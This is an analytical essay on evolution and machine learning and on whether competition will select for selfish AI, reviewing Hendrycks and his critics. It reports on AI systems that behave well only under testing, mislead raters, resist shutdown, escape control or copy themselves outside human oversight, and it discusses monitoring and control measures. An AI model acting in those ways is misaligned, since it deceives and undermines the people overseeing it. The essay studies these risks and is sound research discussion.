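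Biologists call this the discrete replicator equation. The denominator is the population's average fitness, so variants with above-average fitness gain share and those below average lose it. If two variants start with shares of 0.5 each and have fitness 2 and 1, the average is 1.5 and the new shares are 1/1.5 = 0.667 and 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. After another generation, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence, has the same form. If two explanations seem equally likely, and the evidence had a probability of 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, then multiplying the belief in each explanation by the probability of the evidence under it, and dividing by the total, again gives 0.667 and 0.333. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the two formulas term by term: a variant's share corresponds to the prior belief,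 its fitness to the probability of the evidence, and its new share to the revised belief. The replicator equation is more general, since a variant's fitness can depend on how common the other variants are.

Computer scientists use a similar rule, called multiplicative weights, to combine advice from several experts. After each round they multiply expert *i*'s weight by 1 + *ηℓ*ᵢ, where *ℓ*ᵢ is the payoff from that expert's advice and *η* sets the speed of learning, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. With *η* = 1 and payoffs of 1 and 0, the multipliers are 2 and 1, and two equal weights become 0.667 and 0.333. Edhan, Hellman and Nehama (2021), in *Making the most of potential*, derive the replicator equation as a special case of this rule. They use this to show that an asexual population, however its environment varies, eventually achieves the average growth rate it would have had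 if all its members had carried the best genotype from the start. The match depends on the rule's settings, and *Game changing mutation* reports that the rule does not approximate replicator dynamics under the settings used in one well-known application to sexual reproduction.

None of this makes learning Darwinian. The equation holds for the shares of any quantities that each grow by their own factor, such as the balances of two savings accounts with different interest rates, so it doesn't require reproduction. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009), which identified the match independently of Harper, describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation. The equation cannot introduce new variants, because a share of zero stays at zero. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out that the match with Bayes'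 theorem therefore fails once mutation enters. Mutation can create a new variant, but no evidence can raise the probability of a belief that started at zero. The match also assumes an infinitely large population, in which chance plays no part.

### How gradient descent differs

Training a network normally involves one set of weights. For example, if the error for a single weight *θ* is (*θ* − 3)², the best value of *θ* is 3. When *θ* is 1, the slope of the error is −4, so raising *θ* reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent adds 0.01 × 4 to *θ* and moves it to 1.04.

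Selection can produce nearly the same movement. If a large population of networks has values of *θ* that vary around 1 with a variance of 0.01, and each network leaves offspring in proportion to *e* raised to minus its error, the average *θ* in the next generation is 1.039. Buckman argues more generally, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, that under a few assumptions evolution changes each trait, on average, in the direction of the fitness gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a network, is then a far more efficient way to calculate the same update.

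The agreement concerns the average change, which the two processes reach differently. Selection requires many networks that differ from one another, and it has to test them all. Mutations occur more or less regardless of whether they will help. Iacovacci likens each one to a natural experiment in which the parent is the control and the mutant offspring receives the treatment. Gradient descent has no population and copies nothing. It calculates which change would help and makes it, without testing variants first.

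Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. In the example, only a third of the original variance would remain after a hundred generations without mutation, so the same slope would move the average only a third as far each generation. In gradient descent, by contrast, developers can keep the step size constant for as long as they like.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, expresses both processes in one formula:

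Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *f* is the slope of performance, **M** determines how far a given slope moves the parameters in each direction, *b* covers effects such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is noise. In an evolving population, **M** is the variation among individuals. In plain gradient descent, it is a step size developers choose. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, and like that equation, it only divides change into components. It shows that selection and gradient descent can be written in the same form, but not whether they share a mechanism.

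Training is noisy in practice because each step estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Frank argues that when noise outweighs the slope, the weights move around within a region, and the positions they pass through over time act like a population. But these are successive positions of one network, so they never coexist, and none leaves more descendants than another. Genetic algorithms do use real populations. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe them as testing many networks and starting the next generation from randomly altered copies of the best performers.

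Biologists have begun to argue that adaptation does not always require selection. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) describe systems that are disturbed from time to time and whose internal connections give way slightly under stress. Such a system reorganises itself the way a neural network learns associations, and it can come to solve difficult problems even though nothing in it reproduces. *Design for an Individual* uses similar learning models to explain how separate organisms might become parts of a larger one before selection can act on the larger one. So a trained network can look well adapted without a Darwinian history.

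### Competition without copying

Circuits could still compete as plants compete for light, with the growth of one reducing the growth of another. Training allows this in at least two ways. Once one circuit has reduced the error, less error remains to strengthen another circuit that does the same job. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a circuit weakens unless training keeps strengthening it.

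*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) looked for competition in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock makes 2. These networks come to represent the numbers as points on a circle, placed either in their usual order or in larger steps around it. Each arrangement has its own frequency, and a clock with 59 numbers allows 29 arrangements. The random starting values contain a faint trace of all 29, but only three to five survive training.

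Circles with a stronger initial trace survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across ten sets of starting values, each run 50 times. When the experimenters changed one circle's strength before training, it survived nearly every time if it was much stronger than average and rarely if it was much weaker. Networks with more room to represent each number kept more circles, as expected if the circles compete for space.

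The circles also cooperate. When the experimenters removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the arithmetic. With two circles it still made considerable errors, and with three it made almost none. Ding and colleagues first tried to describe the interactions with the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. These fitted the data closely but had so many adjustable terms that they could not reproduce the course of training. A simpler linear equation did better, and the fit suggested that some pairs of circles help each other and others compete. This evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to suppress one circle halfway through training and measure whether the circles it appeared to compete with grow faster.

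That test matters because a winner can emerge without competition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses the same task mathematically, assuming that the neurons don't affect one another and that all frequencies start equally strong. Under these assumptions, each frequency within a neuron grows independently of the others. The frequency whose phases were best aligned at the start stays ahead throughout, and the others would have grown no faster without it. The bacteria in Lewontin's unlimited broth also diverged in number without competing, but they did so by dividing.

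Training starts with traces of all the possible circles and ends with a few, but the circles don't reproduce, so none of the survivors descends from another. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, 2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection from the persistence of systems without clear reproduction or lineages, and the circles belong in the second category. Networks also sometimes revived a circle whose initial trace was close to zero, whereas the replicator equation does not allow a variant that has died out to return.

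For evidence of real selection among a model's parts, an experimenter would have to find that training copies a circuit elsewhere in the network, that a change to the original reappears in the copies, and that some changes lead to more copies than others. Developers could do the copying themselves by enlarging a network with duplicates of its own layers, but the number of copies would then depend on their plan unless they chose which layers to copy by performance.

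### Coalitional Darwinism

The 2026 essay *Fruit of Preterition* approaches networks through the genome. Its thesis, "coalitional Darwinism", is that noisy selection on genome structure can bind separate replicators into coalitions, some of which become individuals.

The argument starts with chance. In a population of effective size *N*, a variant whose fitness differs from the others' by a fraction *s* spreads or disappears reliably only if *sN* is at least about 1. In a population of 1,000, luck swamps any advantage below 0.1 percent. A trait that costs its carriers *s* but eventually benefits their lineage by a larger amount *d* can therefore survive if

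1/*d* ≤ *N* ≤ 1/*s*.

If a trait has an initial disadvantage of 0.1 percent and a later benefit of 1 percent, the population has to number between 100 and 1,000. In a smaller population, chance outweighs the benefit as well as the disadvantage, and in a larger one, selection removes the trait before the benefit appears.

The essay illustrates long-term benefits with two tribes. One lives in a garden, where each generation has a 99 percent chance of multiplying tenfold and a 1 percent chance of dying out. The other lives on a heath and always grows by 10 percent. Average growth is much higher in the garden, but a tribe there has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500. Over a long enough period, the heath tribe outlasts the garden tribe, and a mutation that made its descendants prefer the garden would be almost as bad for the lineage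 as a lethal one.

The essay's account of coalitions starts with chemical networks in cells, many of which have a bow-tie shape, with many pathways running into and out of a small central core. The essay proposes that a pathway with too little effect for selection to improve it gains influence by connecting to the core, but loses finer control over its own output. As selection improves the arrangement, a pathway loses more by leaving it. Organisms that benefit from cooperating in groups may similarly lose the ability to defect. If they also exclude outsiders, police cheats and come to reproduce together, the group becomes a new individual and its members act as its genome.

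The members never become perfectly cooperative. Suppose a member gains *s* by cheating and thereby costs the whole *r* times as much. The cheating can persist if

1/*N*(members) ≤ *s* ≤ 1/(*r* × *N*(wholes)).

With a million members, a thousand wholes and *r* = 1, any gain between 0.0001 and 0.1 percent is large enough for selection among members to favour it and too small for selection among wholes to remove it. The essay adds that this remaining conflict supplies variation that can later benefit the whole.

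The essay derives only part of this account, even for genomes. The inequalities come from simple models, and the essay calls the reasoning behind the first inequality "very heuristic". It supports the bow-tie and the birth of new individuals with examples and plausibility arguments, and acknowledges that other causes may explain the examples better. It derives nothing for neural networks, describing the whole account as "an elaborate metaphor" for them and leaving the mathematics for later. It suggests that policing in a language model might take the form of circuits that detect anomalies.

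Some of the argument might apply even without replicators. The random choice of training examples makes each correction noisy, so a circuit with a very small effect on the error may drift, much as a nearly neutral mutation does. The number of examples per step would then act partly like population size. The idea of coalitions is harder to apply, because coalitions solve the problem of cheating. A part can cheat only if it can gain when the whole loses, and this may not be possible for circuits.

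Edhan and colleagues show what happens when the parts cannot do this. In their model, each position in the genome is like a player in a game where all players receive the same payoff. For example, two people want to meet but cannot communicate. They each get 2 if both go to the concert hall, 1 if both go to the beach, and nothing otherwise. If both start with even odds and update them by the replicator equation, each chooses the concert hall with probability 0.667 in the next round and 0.889 in the round after that. Their average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 and then to about 1.6. The pair improves at every step without coordinating, because whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's.

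Ordinary training resembles this game more than it resembles a genome with driving genes. Every weight is corrected using the same total error, so if a circuit grows in a way that increases the error, the next corrections tend to shrink it. A driving gene can persist despite harming the organism because it also spreads through biased inheritance. Circuits might have a similar second way to persist in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, because those actions also affect what the model learns from. A circuit that steered the model away from situations in which training would weaken that circuit could outlast others without helping the model. This would be a conflict between part and whole even though nothing had been copied.

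### What evolution did to brains

Another comparison is between training as a whole and evolution. Selection shaped human brains through their effects on reproduction, but humans then invented contraception. Some writers on AI safety conclude that an optimisation process can produce a mind that pursues something other than what the process rewarded, and that training could produce a powerful AI that does this. Others reply that humans have still reproduced successfully, since their population has grown from a few million at the end of the last ice age to more than eight billion.

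The two sides are measuring different things. The replicator equation describes only shares of a population. If a small family line averages two surviving children per couple while everyone else averages three, its share falls by about a third each generation, however large the total population becomes. Someone who could raise six children but chooses to have two does badly by this standard, unless the smaller family leads to more descendants later. The existence of eight billion people counts as success only if success means large total numbers, and by that measure chickens are more successful, since there are about three times as many of them.

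One could also say that evolution aimed at the desires it produced, such as those for sex, food and the company of one's children. People who use contraception still have these desires, so by this standard nothing went wrong. Or one can treat evolution's aims as shorthand, as Dawkins did with genes that are "trying" to spread, in which case humans had no target to hit or miss. Developers do have intentions, and can compare them with what a model does. Whether a model departs from those intentions is therefore a clearer question than whether humans departed from evolution's aims, but we cannot answer it by looking at humans.

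The outcome isn't final either. The contraceptive pill dates from 1960, so selection has had two or three generations to respond. If a wish for many children is partly heritable, it should become more common.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) objects to comparing training with evolution. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly shift the traits of the next generation. Human culture preserves some of the learning, but genes cannot revise a belief or desire that a brain has acquired. The human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. Midler and Vazquez therefore treat evolution as setting the starting point from which a network learns. On that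 view, evolution corresponds to developers choosing a network's design and training method, and gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Training adjusts the weights that produce the behaviour, and developers can inspect the result and train the network again.

This weakens the inference from contraception to AI, but it doesn't show that training instils the right goals. People also learn within a lifetime, and they often learn to want things their parents and teachers didn't expect.

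Even if the comparison were sound, it would supply only one case. Suppose someone has no idea how often an optimisation process produces a mind with the wrong goals, and so considers every frequency from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If they count humans as one failure, Bayes' theorem gives an expected frequency of 67 percent, with a 95 percent range from 16 to 99 percent. If they count humans as a success, it gives 33 percent, with an equally wide range. The estimate depends mostly on how they classify humans, and it assumes that AI training belongs in the same category as evolution, which is the point in dispute. Humans are also not a random sample. People discuss them because their history is so unusual, and most other species never had the means to separate sex from reproduction.

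The analogy between evolution and machine learning would be more credible if people could use it to predict things about AI that nobody had yet observed. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* collects parallels between the two. For example, people who craft inputs to fool AI systems usually beat those who defend against them, and arms races are also common in nature. But researchers already knew this about AI systems, and evolution is varied enough that almost any finding has a parallel in it. To test the analogy, researchers would need to use it to write down a prediction before the experiment, and that prediction would have to differ from what they would expect from understanding gradient descent alone.

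## Whether competition will select for selfish AI

Once trained, AI models can compete as replicators, even if training itself involves no such competition. Companies run huge numbers of copies of some models and abandon others, so the traits that help a model succeed become more common. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make this process favour systems that spread at people's expense, even if nobody intends to build them. Much of the later debate about selection and AI responds to his argument.

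### From competition to selfish systems

The argument's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different AI systems because companies, armies and private users want different things. New systems resemble old ones because developers adapt earlier models, and reuse known designs and data even when they train a model from scratch. He counts this as heredity because he thinks heredity only requires successive versions to resemble each other. People also copy or imitate some systems more than others.

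These conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks proposes that competition does. He imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals together with limits, such as a ban on breaking the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent has more options than the law-abiding one, so it sometimes earns more, and competitors copy it or lose business. Human supervisors cost money, so companies stop checking the agents' work after months or years without a mistake. They give the agents vaguer instructions, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Nobody in the story wants to hand over control, but each company does so to keep up with the others.

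Competitive pressure is harsher for armed forces. Suppose commanders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their weapons if they let AI make more of the decisions, but are sure they will lose the war if they refuse and the enemy doesn't. They may well take the gamble, and the enemy's commanders may reason the same way.

Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that competition already pushes in this direction. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. In the 2010s AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but its reasons for a move were much harder to inspect. Developers had given up some understanding in return for performance. This is good evidence that they will accept opaque systems, but weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish ones, since a program can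 be hard to understand without spreading in ways that harm others.

Hendrycks considers it settled that selection acts on AI systems, but not how strong it will be. He expects strong selection if AI systems change quickly, come in many varieties and compete intensely. He suggests that a generation of AI systems could eventually take minutes. That is plausible for an agent's instructions and memory files, which a program can rewrite at any time, but less plausible for large models as long as each takes weeks or months to train.

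### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense because their mother can then bear his own cubs sooner. Because the definition is about information rather than individuals, an AI that sacrificed itself for others with similar weights would still be selfish. For simplicity, Hendrycks often applies the word to any AI that is kind to other AIs but not to humans.

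*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits differently, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. A trait can fit one definition but not the other. A translation program that people copy because it translates well spreads its information without reducing anyone's influence. A badly designed trading program could take decisions away from people even if nobody copies it.

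Hendrycks's examples of selfish AI are very broad, including an AI that takes over someone's job, one that helps researchers build better but less interpretable models, and one that people keep because it begs them not to turn it off. If replacing workers is enough to make a machine selfish, then power looms were selfish too, and selection for selfish machines began long before AI. The second premise is then close to true by definition, but it gives no particular reason to expect systems that deceive people or resist control.

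Hendrycks has to show that the more dangerous traits lead to more copies, and he makes a case for several of them. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Human raters reward answers they believe to be correct, so a model capable of more accurate answers can score higher by repeating their mistakes. A system that a company depends on for its daily operations is more likely to be running a year later than one it can easily switch off. And an agent with more money and influence may be better at achieving whatever its owner wants, which encourages others to adopt it.

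These are reasons why such traits could spread, but they don't measure how often that happens. Hendrycks also acknowledges that the traits can backfire, because an agent that keeps all its power may lose to one that shares it with similar agents. Selfishness in his sense therefore doesn't always lead to hoarding power or even to self-preservation.

### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

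Cooperation is common in nature, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would extend to humans and AI. Under Hamilton's rule, helping spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper. An AI system and its user have essentially no heritable information in common, so *r* is about zero and the condition isn't met for any help that costs the AI something. (Hendrycks misstates the rule, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness when it must be less than relatedness, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this.) Copies of one model are as alike as the cells of a body, so if kin selection operated among AI systems, it would favour loyalty to each other.

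Reciprocity works between strangers too, but only while each can offer something the other wants. Hendrycks observes that people cooperate with one another but seldom with ravens. He expects AI systems to trade favours only among themselves once they can do everything better than humans. He also argues that a group of humans and AIs would outcompete a group of AIs alone only if the humans added something, and that competition between groups tends to make their members hostile to outsiders, as among chimpanzees.

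According to Hendrycks, the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right way to treat others depends on three assumptions: that reasoning can discover moral truths, that these truths are good for humans, and that an AI which knew them would act on them. An AI that sincerely tried to maximise the world's total pleasure, for example, might decide that humans use too much space and energy.

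The arguments about reciprocity and groups assume that people no longer contribute anything AI systems need. That isn't true while people build the chips, pay for the electricity and decide which models to keep. The arguments therefore concern a later stage and don't show how AI systems would become selfish before then.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He proposes several overlapping safeguards, each with gaps that the others might cover.

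Some proposed safeguards would change the AI itself. Developers could give it a "moral parliament", a simulated assembly in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be right. The delegates bargain, and the AI follows the result. A separate module could act as a conscience by blocking unacceptable actions, and researchers could inspect a network's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks expects selection to weaken these safeguards. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, and an AI might likewise behave well only while being tested.

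Other proposals concern the world around the AI. Many AI systems, with human help, could band together against any one that tried to dominate. Hendrycks calls such an alliance an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the rest combined, or if the systems colluded against people. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation and agree on treaties. Developers could also build AI systems whose spread depends on human wellbeing, though Hendrycks suspects that AI systems would eventually evolve ways around this dependence.

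In his conclusion he recommends more safety research, no legal rights for AI for several decades, and cooperation between companies and between countries to remove the competitive pressure. Cooperation addresses the cause he identified. If competition determines which AI systems spread, a developer that adds safeguards on its own may lose to one that doesn't.

### Cowen's request for a model

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks's paper contains no formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and Cowen could not see how Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without one.

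People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. Users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they liked it better, and few people want a ruthless assistant. People can also make an AI's rewards depend on its results, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. Economists call this a principal–agent contract. If an AI is indifferent to risk, such a contract could in theory get as much out of it as perfect supervision would. If it prefers to avoid risk, it will do too little work, but usually still some. If it does nothing useful, people may stop investing in it.

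Even a tiny model shows why this matters. Suppose the number of law-abiding agents stays constant. Agents that break the law when it pays earn their owners more, so their numbers grow by 10 percent each round, except that owners scrap any agent that gets caught. If the chance of getting caught in a round is *q*, the number of lawbreakers changes by a factor of

1.1 × (1 − *q*).

This is greater than 1 only if *q* is below about 9 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, lawbreakers that start as one agent in a hundred make up half of all agents after 104 rounds, but if it is 15 percent, they die out. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both cases.

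So the conclusion depends on quantities that Hendrycks does not estimate. He gives reasons to think that *q* will fall, since a capable agent can learn when someone is watching. He also has an answer to Cowen's first point, because people choose what pleases them based on the evidence they see, and flattery also pleases them. Experiments on competition for customers are needed to find out how far pleasing customers departs from serving their interests. A further difficulty is that Cowen's contracts work only on an agent that values the payment. Continued use could serve as payment, but only for an AI that acted as if it wanted to stay in use.

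### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich, who offer the best-developed critique of Hendrycks, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are so easy to meet that meeting them doesn't support his prediction. AI development is far from the typical biological case on most dimensions of Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" framework.

One difference between AI systems and living things is how accurately they are copied. When a cell copies its DNA, at most about one letter in ten billion is wrong after the cell corrects its mistakes, which is less than one change per copy of the human genome. The remaining errors supply a small but steady amount of random variation. Computers copy files with almost no errors, so variation in AI models has to come from elsewhere, mostly from people who deliberately change them. Boudry and Friederich complain that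 Hendrycks doesn't explain what the main source of variation will be.

Engineering also differs from natural selection in the size of its steps. Natural selection works best when small changes have small effects on success, because a population can then improve a little at a time. Engineers can replace a whole design at once because they have some idea of what will work.

Borrowing between competitors also matters because it mixes lines of descent. If every laboratory adopts a successful training method within a year, we can no longer learn much from the fate of the models descended from the first model to use it. But the training method is also a replicator, and it may spread because it makes models more popular, whatever else it does to them.

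Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. People use it to decide which changes to try and which results to keep. The second use matters more, because even random changes can lead to something useful if someone with a purpose chooses among them.

Their main charge against Hendrycks follows from this. They say he counts AI development as natural selection by using a definition broad enough to include dog breeding, but then predicts the traits that blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks had defended this in an appendix, where he argued that people who choose AI systems under competitive pressure don't really choose freely. In his view, they pick what keeps them in business, so nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection.

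Both sides therefore agree that humans make the choices, but disagree about how much freedom competition leaves them. A company that would go bankrupt without the most ruthless agent has little of a breeder's freedom to choose which traits to select. If customers, insurers and the courts all punish ruthlessness, the company can choose a less ruthless agent and stay in business.

### Domestication

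Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control which of its members reproduce. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems have so far been fully domesticated. GPT-4 has a successor because a company decided to build one, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild, and the company had reasons to avoid a model that showed signs of deceit or power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects the systems that serve people slightly better to multiply with each generation.

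One can still describe this in terms of selfish replicators. For example, the genes of cocker spaniels have spread by giving dogs floppy ears that people find appealing. Boudry and Friederich accept that this description is true but find it pointless, because the breeders' tastes already explain the ears. Describing genes as selfish is useful mainly when nobody is choosing which ones spread.

Competition doesn't have to ruin domestication either. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the resulting lawsuits helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

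Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to manage than aircraft or reactors. It has far more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known failures such as the loss of a reactor's coolant. Its developers also understand it less well. But Boudry and Friederich point out that people bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance worked. Sometimes this went wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

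The comparison with airlines is encouraging only where customers are exposed to the danger themselves and failures are widely reported. If an AI system helps its user at someone else's expense, the user has no reason to complain and the victim may never find out. Customers then select for harmful systems, or at least not against them, and safety depends only on regulation and liability. The potatoes show a different risk, because the breeders controlled reproduction completely and still got a trait that nobody had selected for.

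Hendrycks would probably also object that an AI could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so the argument is circular. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if systems became more deceptive over many generations without their developers noticing and selecting against the deception.

Selection can favor deceptive behavior even if no AI plans to deceive. If some models happen to behave better in tests than in use, and developers keep the models with the best test results, that difference can grow from one generation to the next. Whether it does depends on how often developers discover the difference and act on it. They do sometimes withdraw models that misbehave.

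Boudry and Friederich's conclusion is conditional. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, with some source of variation, they would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. Blind selection could then produce systems that fight for resources and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this danger would be grave. They add that selection might not be blind even then, because a sufficiently intelligent AI might deliberately direct its own development. People would still have no control over the result.

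### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the feral case is closer than this suggests. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) concerns AI systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can evolve (quoted in The NESS, 2026). They fear a move from breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, to ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does.

The three scientists argue that the ability to evolve greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, since evolving systems could become dangerous well before they are as clever as people. They think some current techniques are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to write new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry, who quotes the paper at length in *Are the Brooms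 Multiplying Yet?*, objects that humans chose the tests, so the process still counts as breeding.

The three scientists also doubt that domestication is the right comparison. Breeding cattle for milk or maize for larger ears doesn't make either harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control domesticated species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of the three works, says the worry is that control erodes as benchmark scores rise. Boudry replies that chess programs have been far better than any human for years without becoming harder to control. Chess is a weak test, though, because a chess program only chooses moves. An agent that can write software, spend money and contact people has many more ways to affect whether someone switches it off.

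Another objection is that many people will do the selecting, because anyone can copy and modify an openly released model. Its developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since medieval farmers developed their crops without a central plan, and that when people want different things, selection should push AI systems in different directions. This is reasonable if their purposes really differ, but they can still all favour a trait that serves each of those purposes. For example, a salesman, a researcher and a fraudster might all prefer an agent that finishes its task without stopping to ask permission.

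Boudry compares AI systems that people select for how well they hold users' attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm is real, but it comes from human greed rather than blind evolution. That distinction matters for deciding whom to regulate, but it makes little difference to the smoker. Cigarettes clearly spread because they are addictive, a feature that harms the people who sustain them.

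An AI agent evolving in the open could also copy working code from elsewhere, whereas animals usually have to wait for useful mutations. Such copying may make evolution less Darwinian, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it doesn't make the result any safer. Antibiotic resistance, for example, has spread partly because bacteria acquire genes from each other.

TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* summarises the three scientists' main warning about control, which also draws on antibiotics. Any measure that removes most copies but not all favours those that can escape it. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent are running, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. A clean-up deletes 99.9 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. After two rounds, about one ordinary copy and 25 hidden ones remain. If these survivors multiply,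 the same clean-up will be much less effective.

Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but he expects a lasting contest rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help hunt down the others. These are reasons to think extinction is unlikely, but parasites can do enormous damage without wiping out their hosts.

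In the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, the three scientists propose three kinds of intervention. They would restrict when AI systems may replicate, and treat model variants as genetic material, tracking what passes from one to the next. They would also change the selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, which appeared in July 2026 with a reply from the three scientists. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be very dangerous but thought they had overstated how near it was. His essay *What Does AI Want?* continues the argument and answers most of the points in their reply.

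The first concerns breeding itself. Müller and colleagues argue that even breeders in full control can go wrong, because they will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits their ability to detect rare catastrophic failures. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, since at that rate about one in twenty such series of tests would find nothing. A system handling 10 million tasks a day would then fail about 3,000 times daily. This assumes that the tests resemble real use.

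Boudry grants that this is a risk but answers that breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing animals by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. The precedent is less comforting for AI, because a breeder who misses a rare defect may get a few bad dogs, while a company that misses one in a model can put millions of copies with the same defect to work within days.

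Müller and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether deception in AI evolves or emerges from training. Either way, it gives an AI leverage over people, and a system that can act on its own might use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, which contains plenty of deceit, and they continue a story about a rogue AI as readily as a love story. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the mimicry works. According to Boudry, whether a language model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies.

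Researchers can check that last claim, and it probably isn't always true. If users rate a misleading answer more highly, and the developer uses those ratings to choose the next version, successful deception does affect what gets copied. Boudry's argument is stronger when he points out that developers who notice deception usually retrain the model to remove it. Which of these two pressures is stronger is an empirical question.

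The underlying disagreement is about goals. Boudry distinguishes the persistent drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets that people give to software, and doubts that greater intelligence turns such targets into drives. He writes that a language model will do nothing without a request. This describes a chatbot better than an agent, which can work for days after a single instruction. But such an agent still needn't care about its own survival, so his distinction holds even if the example is out of date.

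Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves to other machines as evidence of how close the danger is. These tests don't show that such copies could last outside the tests, or that they would vary in ways that affect their success.

The two sides also argued over an analogy in *Evolvable AI*, which had asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has only ever been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people knew the routes by which new diseases reach humans before the pandemic and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many experts had considered influenza the more likely threat, and he expects feral AI to be at least as hard to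 predict.

Rana and Singh, whose letter followed a week later, left the question of timing aside. They argued that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to regulators until someone can measure where a system stands. They proposed checking five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
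- whether anything makes those versions vary
- whether rewards, popularity, survival or the evasion of controls favour some versions over others
- whether it has access to the internet, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures

Developers of powerful agents would record the lineage of everything that can pass between versions. They would release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and only if each variant carried a signature they could revoke. The agent would also have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

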